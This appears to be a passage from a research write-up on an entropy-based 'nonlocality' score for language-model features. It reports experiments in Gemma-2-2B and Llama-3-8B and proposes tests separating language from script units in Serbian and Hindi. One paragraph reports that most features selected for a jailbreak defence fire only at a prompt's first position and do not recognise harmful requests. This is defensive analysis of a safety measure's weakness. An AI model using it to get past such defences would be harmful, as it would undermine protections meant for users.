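Dividing each influence by their sum gives shares *p*(*t*), and the nonlocality is their entropy in bits:

nonlocality = − the sum of *p*(*t*) log₂ *p*(*t*)

A feature that depends only on the current token scores 0, and one that depends equally on eight tokens scores 3. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature for the name "Robert" scored about 1, and one for expressions of uncertainty scored about 5.

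To test whether the score tracks abstractness, Lin and colleagues inserted words that usually activate a feature into unrelated text. Features that responded to the words alone tended to have lower scores. When one of these was compared with a feature that depended on context, the context-dependent feature had the higher score 73 to 84% of the time. Higher-scoring features also kept their activation somewhat better when the text was paraphrased, but that correlation was weak (0.27). The ranking of features was fairly stable across encyclopedia text, maths problems and code in Gemma-2-2B, but less so in Llama-3-8B.

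They also used the score to examine 25 features that an earlier method had selected for defending a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. Of these, 21 scored zero because they responded almost only at the first position of a prompt. These 21 features accounted for most of the improvement in safety, even though they didn't recognise harmful requests.

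In the Serbian experiment, if the language set is more abstract than the script set, it should score higher on nonlocality. The researcher would have to compare units from the same layers, because nonlocality rises through the first half of a model, and use the same text, because the two scripts split into different tokens.

The prediction isn't certain, because breadth of context and abstractness are different things. One distinctive word can identify Serbian, so an abstract Serbian unit might depend mostly on that word and score low, while a Cyrillic detector that averages over the last 50 tokens would score high. Most of the evidence for the measure comes from features related to reasoning, so researchers should first check it on units whose response to language and script they already know. The measure is useful as supporting evidence but shouldn't be used to decide which account is right.

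### Parts of the experiment that researchers have run

Several parts of the design have close precedents. Karne compared Serbian in both scripts but measured only the overlap between active features, and suggested patching or ablation as a next step. Verma and colleagues disabled neurons that respond to Hindi in both scripts, but tested the effect only on Devanagari text. The nearest equivalents among attention heads are Gurgurov and colleagues' script heads and Lasnier and colleagues' language heads.

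None of these studies compared matched language, script and shuffling sets of neurons on the same replies, or restored one set after a wider ablation. A Devanagari set would be the easiest to add, because Verma and colleagues' 11 languages already include Hindi and Marathi in both Devanagari and Latin letters. It could be selected using only their neurons for these two languages, and the first useful test would be to disable it while the model writes Hindi in each script.
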